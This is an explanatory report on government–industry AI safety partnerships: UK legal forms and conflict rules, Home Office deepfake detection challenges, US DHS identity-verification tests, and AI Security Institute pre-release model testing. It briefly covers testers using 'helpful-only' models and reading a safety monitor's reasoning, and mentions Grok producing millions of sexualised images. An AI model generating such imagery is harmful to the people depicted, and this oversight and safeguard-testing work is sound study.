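# Government partnerships with large technology companies on AI safety tools

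## What these partnerships are and the rules they work under

In a government partnership on AI safety tools, a public body and one or more technology companies build, test or pay for ways to find and reduce harm from artificial intelligence. The United Kingdom, the United States and Singapore all run such partnerships. Some are based only on a signed statement of intentions, while others are based on a contract or a change in the criminal law.

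A safety tool here means software, a dataset or a test procedure that helps people find, measure or reduce harm from AI systems or their outputs. For example, an investigator can run a video through a deepfake detector to get a score for how likely it is that AI generated or altered the face. Testers use a model test suite to give an AI model a fixed set of tasks, such as requests for help breaking into a computer network, and record how often the model complies and how far it gets. A research grant programme is a tool only in a loose sense, since it pays for other people's work, but many new tests and safeguards start with one. A typical call for proposals might ask university groups for ways to detect when a model deceives its users.

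### Why governments and companies work together

Testers need the companies' cooperation because nobody outside a developer can examine an unreleased model without its permission. Companies also own most of the largest data centres and hold the records of how people use and misuse AI services day to day, which a ministry otherwise learns about from victims and the press. Many of the engineers who know the systems best work for these firms, at salaries few public bodies can match. Britain has the added difficulty that most leading developers are foreign. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, called this a question of both national security and democratic power in an October 2026 speech, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

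Companies need governments too, at least for security. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on the views of more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts, who ranked public-private partnerships sixth among the field's most important priorities. A few private laboratories develop advanced AI, and no single company can fend off hostile states that want to steal or sabotage it. The paper's priorities therefore include classified threat intelligence for the laboratories and public money for protections that no company could justify commercially.

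Another attraction for companies is early warning of faults. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that examines advanced models, has found a large number of vulnerabilities in its tests, according to Narayan's written answer to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence: National Security* (2026). A developer that hears of a fault before release can fix it before criminals find it. Companies that work with AISI on standards also gain some say in what will later count as safe. In late November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asked AI companies to join AISI in developing new ones, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

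Reputation, later sales and the hope of lighter regulation are harder to document as motives, because nobody writes them into an agreement. The regulatory motive is at least plausible. UK policy is to regulate most AI systems at the point of use, as Narayan told Parliament in April 2026. As long as voluntary testing seems to work, ministers have less reason to put duties on developers. When the government announced stronger safeguards that October, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI and society, told ITPro that they contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". A company would therefore have had a reason to join a partnership to head off a law, though this does not prove that any did.

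### The legal forms

The weakest form in common use is the memorandum of understanding (MoU), a written statement of what two parties intend to do together, such as the UK's general agreement with Google DeepMind. A company that joins a consortium or foundation accepts membership rules and sometimes a contract, as in the research consortium run by NIST, the US standards agency. With a grant, a funder pays for work and attaches conditions but does not buy the result.

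A cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) is a US contract under which a federal laboratory and outside partners share staff, equipment and results. The partner may contribute money, but the laboratory may not pay the partner. Under a procurement contract, the government buys goods or services. A statutory authorisation is legal permission to do something that would otherwise be a crime, such as trying to make an image model produce child abuse material in order to test its safeguards.

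| Form | What the parties can enforce | Who owns the results | Is the text public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoU | Usually nothing; either side can walk away | Each side keeps what it brings; joint work needs a further agreement | Often, especially when ministers announce it |
| Consortium or foundation membership | The membership rules, with expulsion as the usual sanction | The rules decide; shared tools often carry an open licence | Standard terms usually; side agreements seldom |
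| Grant | The conditions; the funder can stop or reclaim payment | Usually the recipient, sometimes with a duty to publish | The award and its value usually; the full terms seldom |
| CRADA | Promised contributions, confidentiality and rights in inventions | Each side usually owns its own inventions; the partner can license the laboratory's, and the government keeps free use | Seldom in full |
| Procurement contract | Delivery, quality and price, through the courts if necessary | The contract decides | A notice; above a set value, the contract too |
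| Statutory authorisation | Its conditions, with the criminal law behind them | It does not settle ownership | The law always; individual permissions not necessarily |

UK procurement has the clearest publication rule. Under the government's *Guidance: Contract Details Notices*, an authority must normally publish a notice within 30 days of entering a public contract, and a copy of the contract if its estimated value is more than £5 million. No equivalent rule covers MoUs.

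A partnership can be important without being legally binding. AISI had worked on over 30 of the most capable models by October 2025, and *Artificial Intelligence: Testing* (Narayan, 2025) describes this work as "voluntary collaboration" with developers. A department that buys an ordinary software licence can sue if the supplier fails to deliver, but AISI has no comparable claim on a developer that decides not to share its next model.

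### The UK bodies

AISI is now part of the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government. It began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), and took its present name in February 2025. Peter Kyle (2025), then the secretary of state, explained the new name in a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, saying the institute would focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and leave bias and freedom of speech to others. Kyle also set up a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office. The institute gathers evidence and gives advice, but it is not a regulator. In October 2026 the government promised it an extra £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

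The new prime minister broke up DSIT in July 2026. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) transferred the AI Security Institute (AISI), AI strategy and public-sector AI adoption to the Cabinet Office, and AISI now describes itself as part of that department. Agreements from before the change still carry DSIT's name. Some peers worried about the disruption. Computer Weekly reported that Lionel Tarassenko told the Lords such a reorganisation would take 12 months, or about three generations of frontier models.

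DSIT's work on science and innovation went to the renamed Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (DBIST), while its work on online safety and disinformation went to an enlarged Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport. Narayan's official biography, *The Rt Hon Kanishka Narayan MP*, shows that the minister now answers for AISI and AI strategy in the Cabinet Office, and for AI policy and the national research computers in DBIST. A company that works with the government on both model testing and computing power may therefore deal with one minister but two sets of officials.

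The Home Office is responsible for policing and crime, so its work covers deepfakes and child abuse imagery. Its Accelerated Capability Environment (ACE) takes problems from police and security bodies and finds companies and universities to work on them quickly.

Ministers have less direct control over two research bodies. The Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, is a charity that universities and a research council founded in 2015, and it depends heavily on public research money. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which DSIT used to sponsor, funds high-risk research and has more freedom than most public funders. The Cabinet Office gave DBIST responsibility for science and innovation in its July announcement but did not name either body.

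### Rules on conflicts, information and audit

The National Audit Office's *Managing conflicts of interest* (2024) defines a conflict of interest as circumstances that create a risk that a secondary interest will impair or influence a person's judgement in a role. The perception of a competing interest can also be a conflict.

The *Procurement Act 2023* turns this idea into legal duties for public bodies that make purchases. Section 81 requires a contracting authority to take all reasonable steps to identify conflicts among the people who influence a purchase, including ministers. Under section 82, the authority must prevent a conflict from giving any supplier an unfair advantage or disadvantage. If it cannot remove the advantage, or if the supplier refuses to take the steps the authority considers necessary, it must exclude the supplier. Section 83 requires the authority to prepare a written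 conflicts assessment before it publishes a tender notice and to keep the assessment up to date. The government's *Guidance: Conflicts of Interest* (2024) includes outside experts and secondees from companies among the people to check. It suggests remedies ranging from moving someone away from the decision, or bringing in an independent observer, to running the whole purchase again.

Several kinds of AI partnership are not covered by these duties. Section 3 of the *Procurement Act 2023* generally defines a public contract as a supply "for pecuniary interest" above a threshold value, which normally excludes small purchases and any MoU that involves no payment. ARIA is exempt whatever it spends, because section 2 of the Act makes it an excluded authority, alongside the intelligence services. Even where the duties apply, the authority only has to confirm publicly that a conflicts assessment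 exists, not publish it. The *Guidance* also allows an authority to award a contract directly to an excluded supplier if it sees an overriding public interest in doing so. An authority might find that easy to argue, because there are only a handful of frontier developers to choose from.

The Code of Conduct for Board Members of Public Bodies requires board members to declare relevant private interests publicly, including those of close family, and to withdraw from discussions and decisions in which they have a financial interest. The code applies whether or not the body is buying anything, so it can cover partnerships that fall outside procurement law.

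The Freedom of Information Act 2000 gives the public a right to request information that public authorities hold, and the authorities must normally answer within 20 working days. Private companies are not subject to the Act, but it covers their letters to a department. Officials can refuse a request if release would be likely to harm commercial interests or if secrecy is necessary for national security, but in both cases they must weigh the public interest in disclosure. Information from the intelligence services has an absolute exemption, so officials don't have to weigh the public interest. Reports on AI models can easily qualify for both the commercial and national security exemptions, because an account of a model's weaknesses may contain trade secrets and instructions for an attack. Parliament left ARIA outside this Act too.

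Access to papers is only part of accountability. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, uses a three-part test from the political scientist Mark Bovens: outsiders can observe what a body does, a competent forum can make it justify itself, and that forum can impose consequences. Select committees, the groups of MPs or peers who examine government policy, provide the forum. They take evidence from ministers, officials and companies and publish reports, but they cannot order a department to end a partnership. They can also face delays. In September, the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to AISI's director that a meeting request it had made in July had not been confirmed until that week. The National Audit Office audits departments' accounts and reports to Parliament on value for money. It can show that a partnership cost too much or delivered too little,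 but it does not rule on the merits of the policy and cannot impose penalties.

### Four sorts of conflict

Most of these rules are meant to identify individuals with conflicts of interest, but in AI partnerships the conflict often lies with an organisation, and declaring it does not remove it.

A company may help to set a test that its own product will later take. A firm that sells deepfake detectors and helps to choose the sample videos or the pass mark can tilt them towards what its product does well, perhaps without meaning to. But leaving the firm out has a drawback, because it may know better than anyone in government what current fakes look like. Under procurement law, a supplier must stay out of the competition if early talks with officials give it an unfair advantage that the authority cannot avoid. Those rules do not cover a benchmark that leads to no purchase.

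AISI depends on developers to keep opening their models to it, and a harsh public verdict could make the next developer less willing. A developer's home government can also cut off access. According to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence: National Security Implications* (2026), a minister told the Lords in June 2026 that AISI had been among a handful of organisations with early access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and a peer replied that President Trump had given the company less than 90 minutes to withdraw them from anyone who was not a US citizen. By October AISI was testing frontier models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. There is no sign in this episode that AISI softened a finding, but it had little control over whether it could test at all.

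Safety work can also be tied to sales. Gekker and colleagues are unusually frank about this. Three of them work for Irregular, which sells testing and auditing to AI developers and governments, and they disclose that several of the paper's recommendations could enlarge the market for Irregular's services. RAND, the research organisation where some of the other authors work, gave the full disclosure to independent reviewers and asked them to look for bias in the methods and recommendations. That is a reasonable safeguard for a paper, but commercial influence is harder to guard against when a government accepts free software or computing credits, because the company may benefit years later, when government staff have grown used to its products.

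Finally, people move between governments and technology companies. Matt Clifford, the chair of ARIA and a former AI adviser to the prime minister, took a post at Anthropic that a UK Parliament committee described in September 2026 as a global lobbying role. Company staff also join government as secondees or recruits, and they keep ties to former colleagues and sometimes hold company shares. Declarations and recusal (standing aside from a decision) can deal with a current interest, and rules on business appointments cover jobs that ministers and civil servants take after leaving government. Neither can do much about an official who goes easy on a company in the hope of working there one day. An outright ban on such moves would deprive public bodies of much of the expertise they sought from the companies, and the *Guidance* on procurement accepts that outside careers and networks can be an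 asset to the authority.

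## Testing deepfake detectors with Microsoft and universities

The UK Home Office has spent three years trying to find out which deepfake detectors work. A deepfake is an image, video or sound recording made or altered with AI to pass for real. Police need detectors to sort evidence, and other departments want them for cases of fraud, forged documents and election interference. The Home Office has so far run two competitions and announced a standard test, the deepfake detection evaluation framework. Microsoft, several consultancies and university researchers have helped, and some of them have products or contracts that could depend on the results of such tests.

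### The 2024 challenge

Andrew Tyeloo, who ran data science and AI research at the Home Office, took the idea of a public challenge to the Accelerated Capability Environment (ACE) in late 2023, according to ACE's *Innovative solutions unveiled at the Deepfake Detection Challenge Showcase* (2024). DSIT and the Alan Turing Institute joined in. The organisers held one workshop for policy advisers and another for industry and academics, and used them to draw up five questions.

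Accelerated Capability Environment's *Launching the Deepfake Detection Challenge* (2024) lists the questions, which covered how to detect which parts of a file are fake, how to prove where a file came from, how to use outside data, how software can help people judge, and how "commonsense reasoning" might help. More than 150 people heard the questions at a briefing on 1 May 2024, along with talks from Google, the security company Mandiant and the AI company Faculty.

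Some of these questions did not require a new detector. The consultancy PA Consulting answered the fourth with a report, *Deepfakes*, on how police and courts should work. *Deepfakes* argued that no tool will ever determine definitively whether a file is real, because methods of making fakes advance as fast as methods of finding them.

Teams had eight weeks and a purpose-built platform with about two million real and synthetic files for training and testing. *Innovating to detect deepfakes and protect the public*, a government case study, describes "practical support" from Microsoft and Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, but does not specify what they provided. The organisers received 17 submissions and picked six teams to present their work to more than 200 people from government, policing and national security on 17 July at the Ministry of Sound, a London nightclub.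 The six were Frazer-Nash Consulting, IBM, Oxford Wave Research, Open Origins, the University of Southampton's Safe and Sound team, and Naimuri, a software company that works for police and intelligence agencies. Trista Chen, a research director at Microsoft, gave one of the keynote speeches.

Frazer-Nash, Oxford Wave, Southampton and Naimuri then went to benchmark tests and trials with users. Some of their entries were existing products and others early prototypes. The case study contains no scores, so outsiders cannot tell how well the four did or why IBM and Open Origins dropped out.

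ACE was more open about the problems with the data, concluding that teams need carefully curated data to make progress in such a short time and that a dataset closer to real operations would have helped. The dataset had two million files, but a detector can do well on clean, varied samples and still fail on the blurred, repeatedly forwarded pictures found in investigations.

ACE applied this lesson in its next project, when the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory and the Office of the Chief Scientific Adviser asked it to help improve EVITA (evaluating video, text and audio), a tool for detecting AI-generated content. This time ACE put quality ahead of volume and built a reusable "gold standard" dataset for testing detection models, including models that look for child sexual abuse material. Naimuri and another firm, Bays Consulting, advised ACE. The project produced recommendations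 for EVITA and a repeatable way to test detectors in general.

In September 2025, Jess Phillips, then a Home Office minister, told Parliament that the challenge had led to a tool for evaluating detection technologies scientifically. The tool would give buyers figures to help them choose a product, and the government was considering it as a global standard.

### The second challenge and the framework

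The second challenge took place in January 2026 and had two parts, an online benchmark and a live event. In *UK Home Office Deepfake Detection Challenge 2026*, the trade association techUK listed it as running online from 5 to 30 January and invited anyone with an accurate, fast and reliable detector to register. The Home Office would contact successful applicants itself.

Microsoft hosted the four-day live event at its London offices, and the government led and funded it. Sixteen teams worked through five scenarios: identifying victims, election security, organised crime, impersonation and fraudulent documents. The organisers released a separate dataset for each scenario at different times, and the teams had to decide which files were real, fake or partly manipulated. Interpol and members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance took part. The Home Office put attendance at more than 350, while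 ACE counted over 450 in a post that appears in Biometric Update's *New UK deepfake detection testing framework, challenge aim to meet crisis head-on*.

Unlike a benchmark, an exercise like this can show whether an analyst under pressure can use a tool and understand its output. The benchmark would be a better test of accuracy, because a team's result in the exercise depends on its members' skill as well as its software. The Home Office has not released the benchmark scores either.

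On 5 February 2026 the Home Office announced the evaluation framework in *Government leads global fight against deepfake threats*, which named Microsoft as a collaborator and said the government was "set to develop and implement" the framework. Two weeks later a second government case study, *Science-led collaboration against deepfakes*, described the framework as already launched, with the culture department and the tax authority among the partners. But it promised new standards for industry only "once complete". The framework therefore seems to have existed in some form by mid-February, with the testing unfinished.

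Phillips gave the fullest official description in written answers to Parliament that month. In *Disinformation*, Phillips (2026) explained that officials assess detectors on accuracy, rates of false positives and false negatives, resistance to deliberate attempts to fool them, and how easily investigators can use them on large volumes of material. The results are meant to guide government and police purchases. The Home Office also plans to use the framework to tell industry what it expects of detectors.

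In another answer on the same day, Phillips refused to publish the framework, saying adversaries could use it to get round the defences. An MP also asked whether the government would repeat the challenge, and Phillips promised only that it would keep evaluating detectors. By early December 2026 the Home Office had not published any results, pass levels or account of its method. The latest British news on the framework in Biometric Update's August article on governments' responses to deepfakes, *Deepfakes are forcing governments to rebuild digital trust*, was still the February announcement.

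Security is a good reason to keep the test files secret. A forger who had them could adjust a fake until the detectors missed it, and a vendor could train its product on the same files it would be tested on. Security is a much weaker reason to keep the pass levels secret, because a criminal learns little of use from knowing that a detector must catch nine fakes in ten.

*Robust Deepfake Detection, NTIRE 2026 Challenge* publicly describes the method of an open academic contest, but the organisers tested the entries on files the participants had never seen. They allowed 24 hours for the final run and supplied no labels showing which files were fake. The contest drew 337 participants and 57 final submissions. In the United States, NIST (2026) offers forensic examiners a sample dataset, scoring software and a technical guide to testing a detector and writing up the results for court.

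Secrecy also conflicts with the plan to set expectations for industry, because a company cannot build to a standard it has not seen. The Home Office could brief suppliers privately, but that would favour firms already taking part in the challenge. Some American vendors told researchers working for DSIT that they already felt restricted from British challenges and purchases because they had to join UK government frameworks first, according to Biometric Update's *UK deepfake detection report forecasts continued growth for sector*.

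### How the test data and threshold decide the result

A detector gives each file a score, for example between 0 and 1, and flags every file that scores above a threshold the user sets. To test the detector, evaluators run it on files whose origin they know and count its false negatives (synthetic files it misses) and its false positives, or false alarms (real files it flags).

Lowering a detector's threshold catches more fakes but raises more false alarms, so a detector has no single error rate. Evaluators can plot its catch rate against its false alarm rate at every threshold to get a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and examiners can learn to do this with NIST's scoring software. The area under the curve summarizes the detector's performance in one number. This is convenient for ranking products, but it can hide poor performance at very low false alarm rates, which are the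 rates that matter when nearly all the files are real.

The condition of the test files also affects the result. Messaging apps compress pictures, people crop them or take screenshots, and a forger may blur a fake on purpose. The NTIRE organisers built their contest around this problem because a detector that fails on slightly degraded images is almost useless outside the laboratory. According to NIST's *GenAI* project, detectors' performance falls by 45 to 50% when they move out of their original setting. The law also tightly restricts who may hold child abuse imagery, so most vendors cannot build their own realistic test set for it.

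The usefulness of a detector's flags also depends on the share of fakes among the files. In the policing project that ACE ran alongside EVITA, officers described finding up to a million child abuse images on a single phone. As an invented example, suppose a phone holds 1,000,000 images, of which 1,000 are synthetic. A detector that catches 90% of the synthetic images finds 900. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the 999,000 real images, that adds 9,990. The officer has 10,890 flagged images, of which only about 8% are synthetic.

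If the false alarm rate is 0.1% instead, the detector flags 999 real images, and about 47% of its 1,899 flags are right. At ten seconds an image, checking the flags would take an officer a little over five hours instead of thirty. But raising the threshold to get the lower false alarm rate usually makes the detector miss more fakes. The third row of the table shows the case where the catch rate falls to 60%.

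| Invented case | Synthetic images flagged | Synthetic images missed | Real images flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone, 90% caught, 1% false alarms | 900 | 100 | 9,990 | 8% |
| Phone, 90% caught, 0.1% false alarms | 900 | 100 | 999 | 47% |
| Phone, 60% caught, 0.1% false alarms | 600 | 400 | 999 | 38% |
| Test set of 1,000 real and 1,000 synthetic images, 90% caught, 1% false alarms | 900 | 100 | 10 | 99% |

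The first and last rows describe the same detector at the same threshold. On a test set that is half synthetic, 99% of its flags are right, a figure a vendor could truthfully advertise, but on the phone more than nine in ten are wrong. Plain accuracy, the first criterion on the Home Office's list, can be just as misleading, because a program that called every image on the phone real would be 99.9% accurate without detecting any synthetic images.

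Whoever chooses the data and the threshold strongly influences which product ranks first. The maker of a cautious detector would prefer a strict limit on false alarms, while the maker of a sensitive one would prefer that evaluators count the fakes it catches. There are sensible arguments for both.

The right threshold also depends on the task. When police are trying to identify children in abuse images, a detector that labels a real image synthetic could delay the search for a child who needs help, and one that labels a synthetic image real could send officers looking for a child who does not exist. In its report, PA Consulting distinguished a first scan of a large collection, where the aim is to miss as little as possible, from a later decision on whether a particular file is fake, where certainty matters more. A single pass mark would suit one of these tasks better than the other. The Home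 Office says its partners test detectors across different applications, but it has not said whether the pass levels differ between them.

### What each party does and stands to gain

The Home Office and the police are the customers for deepfake detectors, and they need independent tests. *Deepfake detection technology* (DSIT, 2026), a study the government commissioned from the consultancy PUBLIC, found that the market is still in its early stages. Most vendors are very small firms, and they use different measures and test sets, so buyers struggle to compare their products. Jones told Parliament in *National Crime Agency and Police* (2026) that police forces also buy AI tools for themselves. Few of them could run a trial of this size alone. According to Hanson in *Police* (2026), the government has put £50 million into police AI, which covers facial recognition and control-room automation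 as well as deepfake detection.

The Home Office's reputation is also at stake. It paid for the work, called the framework a world first before it had any results, and told the public it was leading the world, so bad scores would be awkward for the department.

The Alan Turing Institute helped to organise both challenges, and Southampton entered the first. Academics are drawn by access to operational problems and data that they rarely see. The Turing Institute depends heavily on public research money, so it has a reason to stay useful to government departments, but that is different from having a stake in any particular detector.

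QinetiQ, the defence company that ran ACE's supplier network, also owns Naimuri, which was one of the six teams at ACE's 2024 showcase and one of the four that went on to trials. Naimuri also advised ACE on the testing of EVITA. The Home Office pays a private company to run the supplier network, which is called Vivace. QinetiQ had run it since 2017 and won the contract again in 2022 (Accelerated Capability Environment, 2022). QinetiQ announced its £25 million purchase of Naimuri in 2020, in *First quarter trading update and acquisition of Naimuri*, and ACE listed the finalist at the showcase as "QinetiQ/Naimuri".

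None of this proves favouritism. Naimuri specialises in data work for the police, and a fair panel might well have picked it. ACE printed both names, so it did not hide the connection. But in its accounts of the challenge, ACE did not name the judges or mention any step to keep QinetiQ's managers out of the selection. Without the scores, outsiders cannot check whether Naimuri earned its place.

The network's manager has since changed. On 8 January 2026, three days after the second challenge opened, the Home Office signed a contract with PA Consulting, which had answered one of the questions in the first challenge. The Home Office's *Private Sector Partner (PSP) for the Accelerated capability Environment (ACE)* (2026) lists the contract's value as £19.8 million including tax, over three years with a possible extension to five. QinetiQ led the network until March, according to its *Innovation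 Integrator*, so the second challenge took place during the handover.

PA's 2024 entry was a report on working methods, so it has less of a stake in any one detector than QinetiQ had. But under its contract, the Home Office can ask PA to help sell innovations that came out of ACE, including those from earlier contracts, and to run libraries of data or software that might charge for access. PA could therefore end up promoting detectors that ACE had helped to test. According to the contract notice, officials prepared a conflicts assessment for the purchase, but it is not among the more than 20 contract documents that the Home Office attached to the notice.

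Microsoft has more roles than any other participant. It supported the first challenge and spoke at its showcase, hosted the second, and is listed as a collaborator in the announcement of the framework. It also sells generative AI, which people use to make deepfakes, and supplies software and cloud computing to government. Naimuri (2026) lists both Microsoft and AWS among its strategic partners, so both companies that supported the 2024 challenge had a commercial link to one of the finalists.

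In December 2026 Microsoft chose four outside suppliers to provide deepfake detection in Teams, its video-meeting software, according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft picks Reality Defender, Resemble AI as deepfake detection partners for Teams*. The article names two of them, Reality Defender and Resemble AI. Each supplier provides a detection model, Microsoft builds it into Teams, and each organisation using Teams can choose its supplier. The arrangement gave Microsoft a direct interest in the detector market. Microsoft could cite a supplier's good result in a British government test when selling Teams, and would have a reason to question the test if a supplier did badly.

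These interests would matter most if Microsoft helped to choose the test data or the pass levels, and the Home Office has not said whether Microsoft does. Supplying the test files would give a company far more influence over a score than lending a building for four days. Microsoft has built such test data before. *How Britain and Microsoft Are Building a National Deepfake Detection System*, by the software company SoftwareSeni, describes a benchmark dataset that Microsoft's AI for Good Lab developed with Northwestern University and the human rights group WITNESS. There is no evidence that the British framework uses it. When The Register asked Microsoft about the framework in February, the company referred the questions to the Home Office, which did not reply to a request for a timetable or for details of the technology.

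Even so, Microsoft brings the knowledge of current fakes that officials need from industry, and it runs services that criminals try to abuse.

### Critics and the government's case

Ilia Kolochenko, who runs the Swiss cybersecurity company ImmuniWeb, doubted that the framework would bring any systemic improvement soon. In The Register's *UK's 'world-first' deepfake detection framework unlikely to stop the fakes, says expert* (2026), he pointed out that open-source detectors and groups of experts already exist, and argued that the harder question is what to do after finding a fake. He said reputable websites will remove one quickly even without scientific proof, but anonymous sites may ignore the request whatever the proof. He wanted changes in the law around the world instead of unenforceable codes.

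This is a strong objection to using detectors to remove fakes from the internet. It is weaker for police work, because an officer sorting the contents of a seized phone doesn't need a website's cooperation and benefits from a better detector immediately. Kolochenko does have a point about enforcement, since the Home Office has not said what will happen to a company that falls short of its expectations.

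Andrea Simon of the End Violence Against Women Coalition, which campaigned for the law against making sexual deepfakes of people without their consent, welcomed the framework in the government's press release. Simon added that victims should not have to find and report the abuse and then fight to have it taken down, and that platforms "could and should be doing so much more". The framework does not require platforms to use detectors, so a better detector would help victims only if platforms chose to use it.

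Liz Kendall, then the technology secretary, called detection "only part of the solution" and pointed to new offences of creating intimate images without consent and to a planned ban on "nudification" tools, which make fake nude pictures of real people. Nik Adams of the City of London Police, which leads on fraud nationally, expected the tests to help officers keep up with criminals. Evidence from DSIT's market study supports the practical case for the framework, which is that buyers need a common test.

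The evidence for the scale of the problem is weaker. In the first case study, from early 2025, the government projected that people would share eight million deepfakes that year, up from 500,000 in 2023. In its press release of 5 February 2026, it presented the same figure as an estimate of how many they had shared. Two weeks later, in the second case study, it wrote that around eight million "were shared", without calling the figure an estimate. It gave no source or counting method in any of the three documents. Officials probably carried the old forecast forward. If so, the figure is not evidence that the number of deepfakes rose sixteenfold in two years, though it may well have.

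### The American tests

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) runs a comparable series of tests, the Remote Identity Validation Rally (RIVR), and has been more open about them. RIVR covers software that checks people's identity online, such as when someone opens a bank account with a selfie and a photograph of a driving licence. According to Biometric Update's *DHS S&T announces new remote biometric identity validation rally*, the department's Science and Technology Directorate leads it, with the Transportation Security Administration, the forensic laboratory of Homeland Security Investigations and NIST. Vendors submit their systems, and the government tests them at a site in Maryland.

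To test identity document systems, testers photograph genuine and counterfeit cards with smartphones and measure the error rates independently of the vendors (Singal, 2026, *Inside DHS's RIVR*). DHS sets minimum thresholds and stricter goals for each kind of system. In the 2025 round, 10 of the 16 systems that matched a selfie to a document met all the thresholds, but only five met the goals (Biometric Update, *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*).

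The systems for spotting forged documents did far worse. Of the seven tested, only one met the target for rejecting fraudulent documents, and a different one met the target for accepting genuine documents, according to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*. The public can see the same trade-off between missed fakes and false alarms here because DHS published both error rates and its targets for them.

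DHS lists the vendors in these results under aliases, though a vendor can choose to identify itself. Shufti and Paravision did so after meeting the goals for selfie matching. The public therefore tends to learn which vendors did well, but a bank about to buy one of the weak document checkers cannot identify it from the published results. In *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment*, Biometric Update made a similar complaint about an earlier series of DHS tests, suggesting that anonymity could make the findings harder to understand.

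In September 2026 DHS announced that RIVR would add a separate category for detecting AI-generated impersonations, including those in video calls, and planned to start accepting systems in December, according to Biometric Update's *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs*. RIVR has no deepfake results yet to compare with any from the Home Office. From November DHS also planned to ask outside organisations for examples of real attacks, such as face-swap videos. These should make the test more realistic, but a company could both supply examples and enter a detector, creating the same problem of overlapping roles as in the British tests.

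Singal (2026) reports in *DHS puts numbers behind RIVR-2, details new deepfake testing* that DHS published its performance benchmarks for the new round in October, including those for deepfake detection, and intends to name vendors in the following round. Buyers could then see which products had failed. Weaker vendors might stay away to avoid embarrassment, since entry is voluntary.

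## Testing unreleased AI models at the UK AI Security Institute

AISI often tests AI models that nobody outside the developer can use yet, whereas the Home Office can test a deepfake detector once a vendor puts it on sale. At the institute's launch, ministers tasked it with testing new frontier models both before and after release, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. Access was voluntary, and some developers soon withheld their models. In May 2024 the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called on the next government to name the developers that had refused access and report their justifications. The committee considered the refusals a breach of what companies had agreed at the Bletchley Park summit six months earlier.

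AISI's access has improved a great deal since then, but it still depends on the developers' consent.

### How a test works

A test starts when the developer chooses to offer the institute access to a model, and there is no standard notice period. Across the industry, some outside reviewers get more than 20 working days with a model before launch, others get less than a week, and some get no access until the public release.

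The developer also decides how much access testers get. At a minimum, they can send requests and read the replies, much as a customer would. AISI got far more in 2025, when it tested safeguards against biological misuse in OpenAI's GPT-5 and in ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks online. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*, a law firm's summary of the companies' accounts, lists "helpful-only" models among the things OpenAI provided. These are versions that the developer has not trained to refuse dangerous requests. They make it much easier to tell whether an ordinary model that won't answer a question about a pathogen lacks the information or has been trained to refuse. AISI could also read the chain of thought of OpenAI's safety monitor, meaning the reasoning the monitor writes out as it decides whether something is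 dangerous.

Developers have legitimate reasons to limit this kind of access. Each additional person with access increases the risk that someone will steal the model or tamper with it, and details of its training would be useful to competitors.

Once it has the model, AISI chooses the tests and runs them. Its results depend on time and money as well as skill, because an AI agent (a model that works through a task in many steps) tends to get further with more computing power. AISI warned in July 2026 that low-budget tests could lead developers and policymakers to underestimate a model's abilities, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). AISI could also underestimate a model if the developer gives it access only a few days before launch, since the testers would have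 to stop early.

AISI then reports its findings to the developer, which decides what to fix. Narayan told Parliament in March 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies that had dealt with vulnerabilities before release. AISI can recommend a fix or a delay but cannot order either. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, developers assured MPs in 2026 that they would not release unsafe models, but MPs also heard that companies apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their models meet them.

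| Step | Who controls the timing | Who controls the scope | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | The developer, under whatever pressure its home government applies | The developer | Whatever the developer announces; ministers usually decline to comment |
| Testing | AISI, within the time the developer allows | AISI, within the access it has | Usually nothing at this stage |
| Report to the developer | AISI | AISI | Usually nothing at this stage |
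| Repairs and release | The developer | The developer | The developer's own account, if it gives one |
| Published results | AISI and the developer, each for its own publications | The same | General findings, and sometimes results for a named model |

Publication is the least predictable step. In January 2026 an MP noted that Google DeepMind had given AISI early access to Gemini 3, and asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their models. Narayan replied that the government did not give a running commentary on the models under test. In March another MP asked what the department knew of any AISI assessment of Grok, xAI's chatbot. Narayan (2026) gave the same answer and cited "commercial and security sensitivities".

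The government does not follow this rule consistently. A month later, ministers published AISI's assessment of an Anthropic model and named the model. They can therefore announce a result that makes the institute look good and decline to discuss one that might not.

According to Hansard, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds objected that AISI's pre-release analysis of AI models had not prevented Grok from producing more than three million sexualised images. AISI may never have had the model, may have had it but not looked for this fault, or may have warned xAI, which released it anyway. These would be very different failures, and Parliament cannot tell which occurred as long as ministers won't say whether AISI tested Grok.

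### Inspect

AISI runs many of its tests on Inspect, software that it developed and released in May 2024 under an open-source licence, so anyone can use it, read its code or change it. To write a test, a researcher supplies a dataset of tasks, each with a target answer or another criterion for success. The researcher then picks a "solver", which sets how the model tackles the tasks, including which tools it can use and whether it answers at once or works as an agent. A "scorer" then compares the outcome with the target, either by looking for an exact match or by having another model grade the answer.

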